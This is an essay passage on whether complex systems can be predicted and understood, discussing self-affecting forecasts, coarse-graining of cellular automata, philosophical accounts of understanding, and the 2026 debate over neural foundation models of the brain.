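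This limit applies to general methods, and many decisions can be predicted without one. Someone who has caught the same train every working day for ten years can predict that they will catch it tomorrow without first rehearsing every thought they will have that morning. They might be wrong if the train is cancelled or they fall ill, but they will usually be right. They can't guarantee a correct forecast of every choice, including choices that depend on the forecast itself.

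### When forecasts affect their targets

Most systems that people want to predict don't react to forecasts. A tide table doesn't alter the tide, so a tide forecaster doesn't face the opposition that Ben faces from Ada. But a forecast can affect even a physical system indirectly. Scriven pointed out that a forecast of a comet's return might lead people to destroy the comet.

A target that reacts to a prediction may still be predictable if it reacts smoothly. The economist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish a correct election forecast by allowing for its effect on voters. Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote after a forecast of 50%, and would lose 0.2 points for every point the forecast rises above 50%. A forecast of 52% would be wrong, because it would lead to a vote of 51.6%. But if the pollster published a forecast of about 51.7%, the vote would match it.

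Scriven replied that voters may react suddenly instead. Suppose the candidate gets 52% if the forecast is 50% or less, but 48% if it is any higher, because some supporters lose interest once victory seems certain. Then no published forecast of the exact vote can be correct. A pollster who publishes can predict only that the vote will be 48% or 52%. If the candidate would also get 52% without a published forecast, a secret forecast of 52% would still be correct.

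Even a contrary person is partly predictable. If Ada has ten doors and Ben announces one, an onlooker can rule that one out. If the other nine are equally likely, this reduces the onlooker's uncertainty only from 3.32 bits to 3.17. With two doors, the onlooker knows exactly which one she will choose. Scriven also thought that someone could fully explain her choice afterwards, because she could no longer change it.

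## How a simpler system can understand a more complex one

The air in an office contains roughly 10²⁵ molecules. *Prediction* (2010) notes that each follows a chaotic path that nobody could predict beyond a few collisions. A full description would need six numbers per molecule, three for its position and three for its velocity. Yet an engineer can ignore the molecules and use only pressure, temperature and volume to predict that warming the air in a sealed tank from 300 to 330 kelvin will raise its pressure by 10%.

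*Coarse-graining* means replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer variables but keeps what matters for a given question. It is the main way people understand things far more complex than themselves.

### When fewer variables are enough

A description that leaves out details is useful for prediction only if the variables it keeps are enough to predict their own future values. Temperature is often such a variable. If a hot tank touches a cold one, heat flows at a rate that depends on the difference between their temperatures, so you can predict their temperatures in an hour from their current temperatures, without knowing which molecules carry the heat.

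The test can also show that a variable is missing. A tank of air and a tank of air mixed with methane can have the same pressure and temperature, but a spark would affect them very differently. The engineer then has to add a variable for what the gas is made of.

Having more molecules makes the description more reliable. If each molecule is equally likely to be in either half of a room, the number in one half typically differs from the average by a fraction of about 1/√N, where N is the number of molecules. That is 10% for 100 molecules, but only about 3 parts in 10 trillion for 10²⁵. So a larger system isn't always harder to understand, though Hayek's argument might suggest it is. But this depends on the molecules moving almost independently, and a stock market with a million traders isn't steady if they all copy one another.

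In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld describe a toy model of traffic that passes the test exactly. The road is a row of cells, each empty or occupied by one car. At each step, a car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty and otherwise stays put. This is Rule 184, another elementary cellular automaton. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and kept only the number of cars in each pair. These counts determine the counts two steps later, regardless of whether a lone car is in the front or back half of its pair.

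A slightly coarser description, which records only whether each pair contains any cars, fails. Suppose an occupied pair has empty road on both sides. If it has one car, it will be empty two steps later. If it has two, the car behind has to wait, so the pair will still be occupied. To predict which will happen, we need to know the number of cars, which this description leaves out.

### Wolfram's computational irreducibility

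Some systems seem to rule out any such simplification. Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, argued that many physical processes are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to find their outcome is to follow or simulate them step by step. Rule 15 is reducible. It moves the row one place at each step while swapping 0s and 1s, so anyone can write down the row after a million steps without working out the rows in between. An irreducible rule would require working through about a million steps.

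Wolfram reasoned that a predictor can take a shortcut only if its computations are more sophisticated than those of the system it predicts. But some very simple systems are *universal*, meaning they can imitate any computer if they start with the right program. A predictor is also a computer, so it can't be more sophisticated than a universal system. Wolfram Science, the website of Wolfram's later book *A New Kind of Science*, extends this argument to almost every system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple. According to the site, for nearly all behaviour that looks complex, scientists will therefore never find a simple theory, even when the rules behind it are simple.

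This limit doesn't depend on the predictor's size, and a faster computer can still get the answer early by performing the same steps more quickly. The argument is about predicting everything a system does, and Wolfram ended the 1985 article by allowing that simpler computations might answer some questions about irreducible systems. He didn't say which questions, or how common they were.

### A test on 256 rules

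Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such questions in an earlier paper, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004). They tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary cellular automata. For each rule A, they divided the row into blocks of N cells and worked out what each block becomes after N steps. Influences travel at most one cell per step, so this depends only on the block and its two neighbours. They then chose a function P that sorts the possible blocks into fewer classes, and checked whether the classes of three neighbouring blocks always determine the next class of the middle one. If they do, there is a simpler rule B such that

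P(f_A(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = f_B(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃)),

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the three blocks, f_A runs rule A for N steps and f_B runs rule B for one. Running the detailed rule and then simplifying the result gives the same answer as simplifying first and then running the simple rule. Wonham's condition for a controller that keeps in step with the outside world has the same form. If the check failed, they tried another P or another block size.

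Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse rule for 240 of the 256 rules, and it never looked more complex than the original. One of these was Rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. They grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as 1 only if all its cells were 1. The coarse rule was Rule 128, under which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1.

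Working backwards through Rule 146 shows why this works. Three 1s in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, which can come only from seven, and so on. A block of three 1s therefore appears after three steps only if all nine cells in that block and its two neighbouring blocks started as 1. The coarse rule describes exactly the way long runs of 1s shrink.

It ignores everything else. In a random starting row, one block in eight counts as 1. After one coarse step the proportion is one in 512, and after two it is one in 32,768. The forecast soon amounts to "there are no long runs of 1s". That is still correct, but it gives almost no information about the detailed row, which keeps changing in a way that looks random.

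Rule 110 is the most important case, because it is universal and therefore irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained it to Rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 in one step. They used blocks of five cells and counted a block as 1 only if it was 01010. Rule 110 never produces that sequence, so the sequence can appear only in the starting row. The coarse rule correctly predicts that it will never reappear, which Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call trivial.

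They found a better example in a universal automaton designed by Albert and Culik, in which each cell has 14 possible states. When they grouped its cells in pairs and sorted the pairs into four classes, every coarse cell kept its value. The coarse description tracks three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the more complicated activity. However, the original design left part of the rule unspecified. They filled the gap by having cells stay the same, and the result depends on that choice.

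Coarse-graining can also discard details that make no lasting difference. Rule 110 has 4,096 possible blocks of 12 cells, and Israeli and Goldenfeld could eliminate 1,131 of them without losing any of its long-term behaviour. But because the smaller description preserves all of that behaviour, it is as hard to predict as the original. To turn an irreducible system into a predictable one, they had to discard details that do affect its future.

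The 240 successes therefore show that irreducibility doesn't rule out correct large-scale forecasts, but many of those forecasts may be as uninformative as the one for Rule 110. Later searches have the same weakness. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to sort blocks of seven cells into two classes. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, avoided trying them all by abandoning a sorting as soon as it led to a contradiction, and searched up to that size on a laptop. They found 56 new pairs in which one elementary rule simplifies to another, but many of these simplify to Rule 0 or its mirror image, Rule 255. They could not simplify the 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld had failed to simplify.

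*A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata* (Magiera and Dzwinel, 2014) reports that the share of elementary rules with a coarse version rises strongly with block size. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that almost every automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale, but they have only numerical evidence, not a proof.

They also required the coarse rule to never make a mistake, a stricter standard than physicists apply when describing a gas. The 16 rules may still have good approximate descriptions. The gliders of Rule 54, for instance, could help a predictor with too little computing power to follow every cell.

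### One part at a time

Even if no small set of variables describes a whole system, researchers may still be able to study its parts separately. Herbert Simon explained when this works in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Temperatures would even out quickly within a room but only slowly between rooms.

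Suppose a building has ten rooms with ten cubicles each. To predict the temperatures in one room over the next few minutes, we need its ten cubicle temperatures and can almost ignore the rest of the building. To predict how the rooms' temperatures will change over the next day, we need only the average temperature of each room. We never have to think about more than ten numbers at once, although the building has a hundred. Simon called such systems *nearly decomposable* and thought they were common in nature.

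The method depends on weak connections between the parts. It would fail for the imaginary genome in which every site changes the effect of every other site, because no part behaves the same way when the rest changes.

### Notes and instruments

People can also keep part of a description outside their heads. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand requires 100 multiplications of single digits. Few people could remember all the results, but with paper they need to think about only a few digits at a time. A machine with ten switches can't record its whole state in four of them, but it can record that state in a notebook connected to it, if the notebook has enough room.

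A person doing long multiplication can keep the intermediate results on paper and still understand the method. They can explain why each row starts one place further left, find a mistake, and say how the answer would change if one digit were different.

Some instruments do the coarse-graining themselves. A thermometer responds to collisions with an enormous number of molecules and shows a single number, so its user never has to average anything. A computer can work out consequences of a theory that nobody could calculate by hand. But if it produces an answer without giving its user any idea why the answer is right, it extends what the user can predict more than what they understand.

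### Whether a group's understanding is anyone's

People can divide a problem between them. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how a team of sailors worked out the position of a large navy ship near land. Some took bearings on landmarks, another recorded the bearings, and another drew the lines on a chart. The team repeated this every few minutes, which one person could hardly have done alone.

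The sailor at the chart could still see how the pieces fitted together, but in other groups nobody can. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors and argued that no single author could have carried out the whole experiment. In his view, either people can know a result without having the evidence for it, or the community knows it and no individual does.

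The first possibility is less convincing for understanding than for knowledge. A passenger can know a bridge is safe because an engineer says so, and still not understand why it stands. Suppose one engineer understands the steel, another the wind and a third the traffic. Together they can work out whether the bridge would survive a storm with twice the usual traffic and explain their answer, so the group understands the bridge by the definition used here.

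A chief engineer who knows what each specialist contributes and how the contributions combine has a coarse understanding of the whole and relies on others for the details. Most individual understanding of large systems is probably like this. If there is no such person, the group may have an understanding that none of its members has. In that case, the system that understands the bridge consists of the three people, their notes and their conversations.

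### A table and a formula

Philosophers disagree about what understanding requires, and we can compare three accounts using one case. Anna has a table of how far a dropped stone falls, with an entry for every hundredth of a second up to three seconds. Ben has the formula d = ½gt², where d is distance, t is time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. Anna and Ben can both give the right distance for each of the 300 times in the table.

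Daniel Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression* (2019), holds that to understand something is to have a compact representation of it and the ability to generate useful information from that representation. On this account, Ben understands the fall better than Anna because his one line replaces her 300 entries. If he had written down the formula without learning what the symbols mean, he would have the compact representation but not the ability to use it, so he wouldn't understand the fall.

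Henk de Regt calls a theory *intelligible* to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations, as Chirimuuta (2020) explains in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*. Ben can see at once that a stone falls four times as far in twice the time. Anna could notice the same pattern by comparing entries, but she would then be on her way to finding the formula. De Regt and Dieks argue that an oracle would not count as a scientific theory even if all its predictions were right, because nobody could grasp how it made them. Intelligibility also depends on the scientist's training, so the formula might mean nothing to someone who had never learned algebra.

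For Freeborn, understanding requires an internal model that tracks real regularities. Freeborn borrows Dennett's test, on which a pattern is real if a description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts better than chance. If Anna has only memorised the table, she has no understanding in this sense. Ben has some understanding, and he can also give the distance after 2.345 seconds, which isn't in the table. Unlike de Regt, Freeborn doesn't require that a person can follow the model, so a machine could understand the fall too.

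The accounts differ on cases between the table and the formula. Freeborn trained a small neural network on 262,144 points in a space containing a curved surface. A one-line formula defined the surface exactly, while the network used 697 adjustable numbers to approximate it with many flat pieces. The network compressed the data a great deal, so on Freeborn's account it could have some understanding of the surface. But a person reading the 697 numbers couldn't recognise the surface's peak or crater without calculating, so the network would not be an intelligible theory in de Regt's sense. By Wilkenfeld's standard, the answer would depend on who was using the network and whether they could get the information they needed from it.

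Freeborn thinks deep learning systems often have what he calls *fractured understanding*. Their internal variables don't match the natural variables of the thing they model, and they rely on many local patterns instead of a few general principles.

None of the three accounts guarantees understanding in the fuller sense used here. If Ben's formula were d = 4.9t², it would be just as compact and would make the same predictions on Earth, but he couldn't use it to calculate how far a stone would fall on the Moon. He can do this with g in the formula, provided he knows that g stands for the strength of gravity and that gravity is about a sixth as strong on the Moon.

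### A microprocessor with known wiring

If understanding a system depends on finding the right compact description, complete access to it may not be enough. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early Apple and Atari machines. They knew how all 3,510 transistors were connected and could record the state of each one at every moment, which is more complete information than any neuroscientist has had about a human brain.

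Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and its running of three video games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*, as its behaviour. They then applied standard methods from neuroscience. They disabled one transistor at a time, much as a researcher might study damage to part of a brain. Roughly 1,560 of the transistors were necessary for all three games, and about as many made no difference to any of them. Others were necessary for only one game.

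Each transistor contributes to some basic operation, such as adding two digits, and *Donkey Kong* may depend on that operation when the other games don't. So a transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* isn't specific to that game or responsible for it. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the picture, and overall rhythms like those in brain recordings. These results were real, but they didn't explain how the chip works.

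An engineer would explain the chip by dividing it into parts, such as registers that store numbers, a unit that does arithmetic and a clock that synchronizes them. Each part has a simple job, and someone can understand how the parts work together without thinking about individual transistors. The neuroscientific methods didn't produce this description, although the data contained everything needed to check it. The methods might work better on brains, which differ from chips in many ways, but the experiment shows that researchers can't assume they will.

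Even carefully chosen interventions have limits. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning can learn from each other, notes that in the worst case, the number of groups of neurons researchers must silence to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the circuit's size. A circuit of only 30 neurons has more than a billion possible groups. The essay also describes "localization illusions", in which an intervention changes behaviour exactly as expected but leads researchers to credit the wrong part of the network. This weakens the evidence from altering a network's internal state, but that evidence is still much better than evidence from outputs alone.

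### Does better prediction cost understanding?

Accurate prediction isn't enough either. *Trading places* gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease that can cause headaches. A program might use the headaches to predict that a patient's other symptoms will improve, because both follow from taking the drug. But the headaches don't cause the improvement, so treating them with a painkiller wouldn't stop it. A program that had learned only the correlation would get this wrong.

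Chirimuuta makes the stronger claim that prediction and understanding can conflict. Neuroscientists used to predict the activity of cells in the visual system with simple equations. In one, the predicted response rises with the amount of light falling on a certain part of the cell's field of view. A scientist can see what this model implies without calculating, so it meets de Regt's criterion. Neural networks now predict this activity far more accurately, but what they have learned is spread across their connections, and nobody can read it off as an equation.

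Chirimuuta quotes the neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli, who note that researchers know every connection in such a network, how each unit behaves and everything the network has learned from, and still don't understand how it works. This is the same problem as with the microprocessor, but in a system that scientists built to help them understand another one.

Chirimuuta argues for this trade-off only in models of what neurons compute, and her argument depends on what scientists can currently make sense of. If someone found a short description of what a network does, the network could become intelligible without becoming less accurate. Prediction and understanding can also improve together, as they did with Newton's theory of gravity. The trade-off seems to arise when the extra accuracy comes from many small details that no simple description captures.

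Choosing models only by their predictions can even favour the wrong structure. The student models with spurious hidden states still predicted well. In a 2020 study by Tatiana Engel and Mikhail Genkin, described in Nautilus' *AI is helping scientists explain the brain*, some of the models that predicted best were the furthest from the true system.

### False models that explain

A simple model can be less accurate than a complex one and still give more understanding, perhaps because a model doesn't have to be true to explain something. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that take up no space and don't attract one another. Both assumptions are false, but the model explains why halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. The molecules hit each part of the wall twice as often.

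Chirimuuta takes the trade-off as support for a *non-factive* account of understanding. On this account, understanding is a skill or benefit, not simply the learning of true facts, and scientists often get it from idealised models because those models leave out or distort some of the truth. She argues that if understanding meant having the most accurate representation, the move to more accurate models should have increased it.

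Other philosophers think an idealised model gives understanding because of what it gets right. Michael Strevens argues in *Depth* (2008) that a good idealisation is false only about things that make no difference to what it explains. The size of the molecules hardly affects the pressure of ordinary air, so setting it to zero marks it as irrelevant. At several hundred times normal pressure, their size does matter, and the ideal gas law fails.

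Strevens's view fits coarse-graining well. A coarse description succeeds when the details it leaves out don't affect the variables it keeps, and whether they do depends on the system, not on what the scientist finds convenient. But Chirimuuta's point also holds, because people differ in which of these correct descriptions they can use, and the most accurate one may be useless to some of them.

### The 2026 debate in neuroscience

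These disagreements now affect how scientists spend research money. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in *foundation models* of the brain, large neural networks trained on huge amounts of brain data. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink were among those that released or began building such models in 2026. In November, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it. They also discussed whether an explanation must include the body.

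In *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, Zador (2026) fears that AI networks will give neuroscientists accurate answers without insight. He contrasts them with Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, which used four variables to predict a nerve cell's electrical pulse and explained it as sodium flowing in quickly and potassium flowing out more slowly. A theory like this is short enough for a person to work through in their head. Researchers who model the brain with a network they don't understand gain a predictor but are no closer to explaining the brain.

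Zador admits that if predictions lead to better drugs, most people may not care whether anyone knows why they work. The US government spends about 250 times as much on its two main science agencies as on its arts endowment, and he doubts that this is because people find understanding beautiful. But he argues that understanding transfers to new problems in a way that prediction doesn't. For example, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered cells in the visual system that respond to edges at particular angles, and their idea that the brain builds complex features from simple ones later inspired computer vision networks.

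Zador's historical argument is weaker. He compares the new models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions for over a thousand years by adding circles to circles, and says that Newton's theory was barely more accurate. But Kepler's ellipses had already made predictions much better, and Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which no one could have done with Ptolemy's circles. Zador also relies on the network that predicted orbits without learning the law of gravity, although the later experiments showed that this result depends on how researchers give a network its data.

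*Why neural foundation models work*, a more hopeful essay in The Transmitter, starts from evidence that brains allow coarse-graining. Collective patterns describe much of the activity in a population of neurons. Researchers can find the same patterns by recording different subsets of its cells, and the patterns are similar across individuals. The essay argues that this is why foundation models can learn from many brains at once, and that the models can help researchers study the patterns. If so, a network might find the right variables, though not necessarily in a form that people can use.

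*Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) suggests treating AI models as biologists treat fruit flies or mice, altering and studying them in the hope of learning about another system. Researchers can change any connection in a network and repeat an experiment as often as they like, which they can't do with a person's brain. But they had the same freedom with the microprocessor, and the standard methods still missed how it worked. Toneva's plan therefore depends on finding better ways to simplify a network and on checking that the simplified description also holds for the brain.
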